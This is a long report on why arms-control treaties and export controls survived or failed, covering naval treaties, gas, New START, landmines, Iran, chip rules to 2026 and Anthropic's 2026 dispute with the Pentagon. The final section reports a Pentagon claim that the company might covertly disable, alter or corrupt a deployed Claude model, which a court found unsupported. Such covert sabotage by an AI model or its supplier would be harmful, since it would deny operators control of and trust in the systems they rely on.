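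Armies were also unprepared to use gas. It needed special shells, trained troops and protective clothing, and it could drift back over the side that released it. It also contaminated ground that a fast-moving army wanted to cross. In 1939 neither side had enough gas or equipment for a long chemical war. This helps explain why they held back in the first two years, but it explains much less of their later restraint, because by 1944 both sides had vast stocks and American ships had carried mustard bombs to Italy in case the Allies needed to retaliate.

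The legal ban may have worked mainly before the war, by helping to keep armies unready to use gas. Most officers disliked gas, and the treaty gave them another reason to leave it out of their plans and gave governments a reason not to spend money on it. Roosevelt publicly renounced first use even though the United States had not ratified the protocol. Fear of retaliation alone does not easily explain why the United States still did not use gas when, by 1945, Japan had little ability to gas American cities and some American officers wanted to use it on Japanese island garrisons.

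The norm against gas also had clear limits. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed, whether or not they had used gas first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to set morality aside and study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it mainly for practical reasons. The German government murdered people with gas in its extermination camps, so moral revulsion cannot explain its restraint on the battlefield. The threat of retaliation is the best single explanation of which peoples suffered gas attacks. The norm and the lack of preparation probably made restraint easier, since each side began the war expecting the other not to use gas.

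### New START, 2011 to 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 the parties extended it for five years. Each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and together they had completed 328 by early 2020. They also exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

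In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of COVID-19. Neither side accused the other of anything, and both kept exchanging data. This was very close to the hypothetical data-centre agreement in which a pandemic stops inspectors from travelling. By the time travel was practical again, Russia had invaded Ukraine. When the United States sought to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia exempted its sites, complaining that Western sanctions imposed over the invasion made it hard for its inspectors to reach the United States. The inspections never restarted.

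President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 but promised to respect its numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid, then stopped sharing its own data and notifications. Even so, neither side began a large build-up. In its report on 2024, the US State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites could still count missile silos and submarines, but they were much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile, which inspectors had been able to check.

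New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its central limits while the US and Russia negotiated a new agreement, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Six months later the US and Russia had no dialogue on arms control, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should already have started, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

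The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", because the three countries have held formal nuclear discussions with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on a replacement had begun. A serious argument for Rubio's position is that a limit on two countries gets harder to defend as a third expands its arsenal, but the United States gave up the existing limit before it had a better one.

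### Landmines and the war in Ukraine

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Members promise never to use them "under any circumstances" and must destroy their stocks within four years. They report on their progress each year and can ask one another for explanations or send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty has no permanent inspectorate. More than 160 states have joined, but Russia, China and the United States have not.

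Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines over large areas. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that their likely attacker used freely. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, between December 2025 and February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention.

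Under Article 20, a country that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains a member until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop armies from abandoning the ban when they most wanted mines. But the rule also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to withdraw while it is still at peace, even if it would have preferred to wait and might never have needed the mines.

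Ukraine had ratified the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines in 2005 and had not withdrawn before the war. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under Article 20 it could not take effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other members objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

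Ukraine's opponents have the stronger legal case, but Ukraine's argument is reasonable. It is defending itself against an invader that never accepted the mine ban, and its foreign ministry maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a war when Ukraine joined. The International Law Commission wrote its self-defence article partly to stop an aggressor from ignoring the law while holding its victim strictly to it. But the article does not cover rules designed to apply in armed conflict, and a ban on using mines "under any circumstances" is such a rule, since armies use mines mainly in wars. Ukraine's opponents still have no practical way to make it comply.

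### Inspectors in Iran since June 2025

Iran shows what can happen to verification when inspected sites are attacked. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, account for its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

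The inspectors could not visit the sites during the bombing. In early July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose remaining inspectors left the country. Some returned in August to the Bushehr power station and later to other undamaged sites. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded information about the uranium. At that point inspectors still had no access to the bombed enrichment sites and could not confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

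Iran did not leave the treaty and still had a duty to admit inspectors, but the attacks had made inspections harder to carry out and Iran less willing to allow them. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext, because the agency's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first strikes. A government that expects to be bombed also has an obvious reason not to confirm where its most valuable material is.

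Inspectors can sometimes stay during a war. The IAEA has kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station since September 2022, although Russian troops occupy it and shells have landed nearby. Both sides wanted to avoid a radiation disaster, and the staff were there mainly to monitor safety, not to search for a hidden weapons stockpile.

### What went with survival

| Case | What it limited | How parties checked | Shock | What happened |
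|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Tonnage and guns | Notices and attachés | Japanese expansion, then war | Exit by Japan, higher limits, then suspension |
| Geneva Protocol | Use of gas | Visible effects of attacks | Wars in Ethiopia, China and Europe | Breach in Ethiopia; restraint between armies in Europe |
| New START | Strategic nuclear forces | Inspections, data and satellites | COVID-19, then war in Ukraine | Suspension, partial compliance, then expiry |
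| Ottawa Convention | All anti-personnel mines | Annual reports | War in Ukraine | Five exits and one disputed suspension |
| Nuclear inspections in Iran | Undeclared use of nuclear material | IAEA inspectors | Air attacks | Loss of access to key sites |

These few cases can support too many theories. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, the agreements between the world wars offer precedent for "nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance". Any proposed condition for a treaty's survival therefore needs to be considered alongside a case that counts against it.

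Restraint lasted better where a party that broke the rule could expect an equivalent response. The clearest example is the European powers' restraint in using gas against each other, and both nuclear powers also had reason to fear a new arms race after 2023. But Japan left the naval treaty even though American shipyards could outbuild its own. A Japanese navy minister, quoted by NavWeaps, argued that freedom to design more suitable ships would make equal numbers unnecessary. The American threat was also slow, because Congress had to fund the ships and yards had to build them. To deter violations, a response probably has to be quick and politically believable as well as possible.

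Treaties also held up better when outsiders could see violations without the other side's permission. Satellites gave the United States and Russia some confidence in the size of each other's nuclear forces after inspections stopped. But visibility did not save the naval limits. Japan announced that it was leaving the treaties, and its rivals knew roughly what it was doing before they knew how large its ships were. In Ethiopia, there was plain evidence that Italy was using gas, but the League of Nations did not stop it.

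How much a government needs a weapon does not reliably predict whether it will keep to limits on it. Need does help explain the case of landmines, which looked dispensable to Finland and Poland in quieter years and much less so after 2022. But nuclear weapons matter more to Russia than almost anything else in its arsenal, and it still stayed at or near the New START limit for three years after suspending the treaty. It did so because neither side had much to gain by exceeding the limit. Each had more than a thousand deployed warheads, and a few hundred more would have added little.

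Flexible clauses had mixed results. In 1938 the escalator clause let the parties replace one common limit with another, when they would probably otherwise have had none. The new limit lasted about 15 months. The war clause in the same treaty then allowed one country's suspension to lead to others, including one by a neutral country. The Ottawa Convention's inflexible rule did no better, since Ukraine claimed a right to suspend that the convention doesn't contain.

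The most consistent weakness was that a main rival had not joined. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, Japan stayed out of the 1936 naval treaty, and the United States let New START lapse partly because China was outside it. Even so, Norway has kept the mine ban although neighbouring Russia rejects it, and the United States refrained from using gas although it had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Membership makes restraint safer, but governments may also have their own reasons for it.

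### How an AI agreement would differ

A limit on large stocks of AI chips would resemble the naval treaties more than most AI rules do, because satellites can often detect the buildings, cooling and power supply of the data centres that hold the chips. Governments could announce new sites in advance, as the parties to the 1936 naval treaty announced new ships. That treaty required four months' notice, a small part of the time needed to build a battleship. A developer might finish a training run in that time, so an AI agreement would need much faster notice and a faster response.

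The *Yamato* also shows the limits of counting hardware. Foreign attachés could see that Japan was building large ships, but they got the size and the guns wrong. An outsider who counted every chip in a data centre would know even less about the model inside it, because better training methods, which a satellite cannot photograph, can produce a more capable model on the same chips.

A larger difference is that AI models can be copied. Once a government had scrapped a battleship, it could not bring the ship back when war began, and other governments could confirm that it was gone. A company can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere. A government that suspended naval limits still had to build the ships, but a government that had secretly kept a forbidden model could use it the day it suspended an AI agreement.

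Bans on particular uses of AI would resemble the Geneva Protocol, but violations would be harder to recognise. Soldiers exposed to mustard gas knew they were under chemical attack. If two governments agreed that AI should never choose targets without human approval, the victims of an airstrike could not tell whether an officer had approved the target. Their government might respond to a violation that had not happened, or miss a real one.

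In 1922 governments saved public money by cancelling battleships. Investors pay for most data centres and expect profits from them, so a limit on AI would save governments much less, and companies would oppose it. The financial pressure that brought the naval powers to Washington is therefore weaker in AI, at least while investors remain willing to pay.

Inspections of AI data centres could be as fragile as inspections were in Iran. A list of the data centres that hold a country's best chips would help an inspector, but in a war it would also help an enemy choose targets. Remote checks could reduce the need for visits, but governments would still fear attack because the checks would also confirm where the chips are. Governments would probably accept remote checks more readily if they revealed only the total number of chips, though the other side would then find that number harder to trust.

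## Export controls in war and trade conflict, 1950 to 2026

Unlike arms control treaties, which limit the governments that sign them, export controls limit what other countries can buy. The target country has a strong incentive to evade them, and the seller's own firms lose business by obeying. A common view is that governments tighten these controls in war and loosen them under economic pressure. Western controls on China in the 1950s and on Russia since 2022 mostly fit this view. The conflict over AI chips fits it less well, because the United States issued one of its broadest chip rules in November 2026, during a trade truce with China.

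### The embargo on China, 1950 to 1957

In November 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods that their firms should not sell to the Soviet bloc. It was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own law. The Korean War began seven months later. After Chinese troops entered it in late 1950, the United States banned almost all trade with China, and in May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other war materials. In 1952 the allies set up a separate China Committee with a longer list than the one for the Soviet Union. Officials called the difference between the two lists the "China differential".

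The Korean War had led the allies to control exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, and this differential grew after the armistice of July 1953. In August 1954 the allies cut the Soviet list sharply but left the Chinese one unchanged. By 1957 the differential covered about 200 kinds of goods. British critics pointed out that China could get many of them through the Soviet Union anyway. American officials replied that this route was at least slower and more expensive.

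The United States was also losing leverage over its allies. A 1951 law let the president cut off aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the communist bloc, but this threat mattered less as Western Europe recovered and needed less aid. On 8 December 1955, the US National Security Council discussed a British decision to reduce the controls unilaterally, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*. The Americans delayed a confrontation for another year and a half. In the meantime, Britain made wider use of a procedure for exceptions, which weakened the controls before any country abandoned them.

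The government faced persistent commercial pressure at home. On 1 April 1957 the MP Eric Fletcher cited "very widespread demand in the interests of British trade" and asked whether there was any reason for the restrictions other than American insistence, according to Hansard (1957). Hansard also records one peer's count that Viscount Elibank had asked the government about the subject 67 times in two or three years. On 30 May, after three weeks of talks in the China Committee, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Within days officials were licensing exports to China of everything that firms could already sell to the Soviet bloc without a licence.

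Other allies soon followed Britain, and the differential collapsed. But the common list survived, and CoCom kept restricting sales to communist countries until 1994. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971, 18 years after the armistice. Governments had tightened the controls within months because of the war. Commercial pressure took almost four years of peace to loosen them, and it removed only the extra restrictions that the allies had placed on China.

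### Controls on Russia since 2022

The coalition against Russia formed much faster. The United States announced its controls on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada announced theirs within days. By early April the United States recognised 37 partner countries. Taiwan also restricted its exports. American and European officials had spent the winter preparing the measures together, so they were largely ready when Russia invaded.

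The controls covered chips, computers, telecommunications equipment, lasers, sensors, navigation gear and aircraft parts. As with AI chips, the American rules applied to many foreign-made goods, but they exempted countries that adopted similar rules. This gave foreign governments a reason to adopt such rules, since their firms could then deal with their own regulators instead of American ones.

Russia still got much of what it wanted. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for weapons were worth about 10% less than before the controls. Imports of a wider group of critical components were down about 29%. Traders rerouted the goods through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Central Asia and above all China and Hong Kong. Kazakhstan's exports of advanced chips to Russia rose from about $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million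 in 2022. American officials estimated that China supplied about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023.

Import values understate the effect, however, because Russia was paying more for each item. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the price of controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Some of that rise may reflect a shift to better products within the same customs category. But even if prices rose by only 40%, a 10% fall in spending would leave the buyer with about 36% fewer goods.

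Governments therefore tightened the rules quickly during the war and kept them tight, but the trade continued. Making supplies slower and more expensive might be worthwhile against an army that needs millions of cheap components. It would be less useful against an AI developer that needs one large shipment of chips, because a developer with enough money could pay the mark-up once and train on those chips for years.

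### Chips and rare earths, 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have traded restrictions and concessions since the spring of 2025.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths; bars dual-use exports to 16 US entities |
| June–July 2025 | Promises H20 licences | Agrees to speed up rare-earth licences |
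| September 2025 | Extends its blacklist to affiliates | |
| October 2025 | | Extends rare-earth controls to many foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for the H200 | |
| November 2026 | Extends the affiliates suspension by two months; restricts rented computing | Extends the suspension of controls on the 16 entities by two months |

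Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, keeping it below earlier American limits, but a new licence requirement in April 2025 blocked its sale there. The company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. When the government relented in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to the agreement on rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia sold far fewer than it had hoped.

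Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and factory equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 its government announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export goods in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. It said it would review applications case by case for rare earths used in advanced chips. The United States had long claimed a similar power over foreign-made goods. A report by the China Knowledge Network (2026), which the Dutch government funds, describes how export controls grew over a decade from a specialised arms control tool into a means of keeping economic advantages over rival powers.

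China announced its October controls ten days after the American affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they owned at least half. Without the rule, a blacklisted company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. The rule was in force for about six weeks. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its controls.

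That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, prolonged it to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China also extended its suspension of export controls on the 16 American entities by two months, citing the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the American extension as relief for the truce. The American rule has now been suspended for far longer than it was in force.

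In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government took 25% of the proceeds. Under the formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. An exporter must certify that the sales will not cause delays for American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

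These conditions would tighten the rule in a shortage without any new decision. If Taiwan's production fell sharply, Nvidia could no longer truthfully certify that American buyers would get their chips on time. But officials could waive the conditions in a later rule.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the best American chips even though they could not freely buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a developer in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the government control such access (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Industry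 groups and foreign governments resisted such broad power over an international service (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and an earlier version of the bill had stalled in the Senate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap without new legislation. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is. Officials will decide applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

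"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H200s, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

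Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to "linked" data centres, which share work across a network. Suppose a Malaysian company rents 400 H200s to a Chinese developer at each of two linked sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but together they provide 12.6 million, so the company needs a licence. The company would also need a licence if it had bought the chips for local customers and later rented them to the Chinese developer.

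Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster call the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. A company that relied on the bureau's older advice may therefore face a dispute over past as well as future contracts.

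A separate requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters report on the shipments. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports are monthly. The Commerce Department may add countries to the list and has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

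Foundries must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule also gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own chip and have it made in a third country.

One part of the rule loosens controls by formally abolishing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to set up a worldwide licensing system and which the Trump administration never enforced. This also removes the export category for AI model weights. The United States has therefore narrowed access to the chips used to produce models while removing an unused control on the models themselves.

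The rule took effect on publication, three days after the bureau filed it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Agencies often use such "interim final" rules in emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). There was no war or other outside shock this time, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

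Work on the rule began before the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as nearly finished amid criticism of the department. But the scandal probably affected who finished the rule and how quickly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

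The rule came at an awkward time for diplomacy. The government issued it on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect the day he and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Security tool or bargaining chip?

People who regard the controls as a durable security tool can point out that two administrations from different parties have expanded them since October 2022. Morrison Foerster finds a clear long-term trend despite "fits and starts". The ban on selling China the most advanced American chips survived the disputes over the H20 and H200. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued before a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls preserve America's technological, economic and military advantages.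 On this view, the best evidence so far is the November rule, which came in the weeks before a summit. That would have been a convenient time to hold a rule back if the controls were mainly for bargaining.

The opposing view is that any sufficiently painful crisis can lead a government to relax its export controls. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments once "never treated" these controls as bargaining chips, and changed them only in response to an adversary's behaviour, new technology or new threats. The British decision of 1957 is hard to fit into that account because trade was a large part of the reason for it, although Britain was not seeking a concession from China in return. In 2025 the United States suspended some controls in exchange for China suspending some of its own. It also agreed to license the H20 and H200 chips in return for a share of the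 revenue, which does not reduce any risk the chips would pose in the hands of the Chinese army.

Trump's comments support the bargaining view. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Delay of this kind erodes export controls, though the Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024.

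Each view explains a different part of the record. The United States has so far kept the ban on its best chips, but it has bargained over additions to the ban, such as the affiliates rule, and over chips a generation or more behind. The November rule could turn out to be a firm restriction or something to bargain over. Its text would let officials refuse nearly every licence to a data centre serving Chinese developers, or grant licences generously after a good meeting. The number of licences granted after February 2027 will therefore be better evidence of the rule's purpose than its wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described "mixed signals" in February 2026, when the H200 licences and the campaign against remote access were both advancing.

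### Why some controls lasted

The target's ability to retaliate best explains how quickly controls loosened. China's October 2025 announcement led the United States to make a concession within three weeks. Russia had no comparable leverage over Western chipmakers, and the chip controls stayed. It did have leverage over Europe's energy supply, and the same coalition acted much more slowly there. The European Union banned chip exports to Russia within days of the invasion, but it banned most seaborne Russian crude only from December 2022 and kept buying Russian gas for years. In the 1950s, China had little to withhold from Britain except its purchases of British goods.

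Unity among suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one willing seller. In 1950, American allies joined the embargo partly because they depended on American aid, and the agreement weakened as that dependence declined. In 2022, most of the main chip-producing economies joined the controls on Russia, but China did not, and it became Russia's chief supplier. The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated, which should make a coalition easier to hold together. But the United States still depends on other governments to catch smugglers, and their laws may not match its own.

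Taiwan, the most important example, does not treat the unauthorised export of AI chips to China as a crime, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). When it made its first known arrests of alleged chip smugglers in May 2026, prosecutors had to charge them with falsifying documents. In June officials were considering controls on the sale of chips above a certain processing power to any customer in China, which would let prosecutors charge the smuggling itself. The officials had not decided how closely to follow American rules, and they expected an angry response from Beijing. Taiwan has also been reluctant to use chip exports to put pressure on other countries. In 2025 it restricted exports to South Africa in a dispute over its unofficial embassy there, but reversed the decision two days later.

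Lost sales loosen controls more slowly than retaliation does, because exporters have to persuade their own government. Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips before the invasion, so few companies had reason to fight those controls. By contrast, Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, roughly 13% of its revenue. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms" that make the protected technology. The November rule may meet less resistance in Washington because many of the data-centre owners who must give up Chinese customers are in Southeast Asia, and buyers with American headquarters keep their exemption in the five added countries.

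## Anthropic's limits on military use during the Iran war of 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over limits the company had placed on its own government's use of Claude. Anthropic would not let the US military use the model for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop the company, and a day later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Anthropic kept both limits, and the Pentagon barred it as a supplier. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the government's treatment of Anthropic.

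### From contract terms to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

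The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every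 Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic also rewrote its safety framework on 24 February, but the court's account of the negotiations doesn't mention the framework.

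On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it had requested. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

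Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Michael finished a four-page risk assessment, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Claude in the war

The military kept using Claude in combat after the war began on 28 February, although the Pentagon had just called it a security risk. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

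Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools in the conflict and also says that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use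 of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

If a person approved each target, this use probably stayed within Anthropic's terms. But a thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Officers may still have approved each strike carefully, since many of them share the work and some targets may have been chosen long before. At that pace, compliance depends heavily on how much human review is needed for a strike not to count as "autonomous". Anthropic could not find out whether an officer had studied a target or just clicked through a list, so it had to take the Pentagon's word that the military was keeping to the contract.

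### The California judgment

The Pentagon had applied its label under two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful.

Section 3252, the statute Lin had to interpret, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems only if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress had meant hidden attacks of the kind a foreign intelligence service might attempt, which are different from a company's open refusal of a contract term.

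She also found little evidence of danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses said that the company can't reach a model once it is running on military systems, that the installed model doesn't change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests every replacement before approving it. The government did not contradict them. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but many other software suppliers could do the same, and Anthropic differed from them only in having lost the Pentagon's trust.

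The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth was supposed to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he merely asserted that none were available. Regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract and one working day after Hegseth had announced the result.

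Lin's most important finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his post, Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". In his assessment, Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth made his threat only after newspapers had reported the disagreement. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing it would not have removed the supposed risk.

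Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving the company no chance to respond before it acted. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, along with its claims against some of the agencies. Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

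### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

The other label rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may hear them. In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the label during the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the judges considered court control over how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict" more serious than a limited financial loss for one company.

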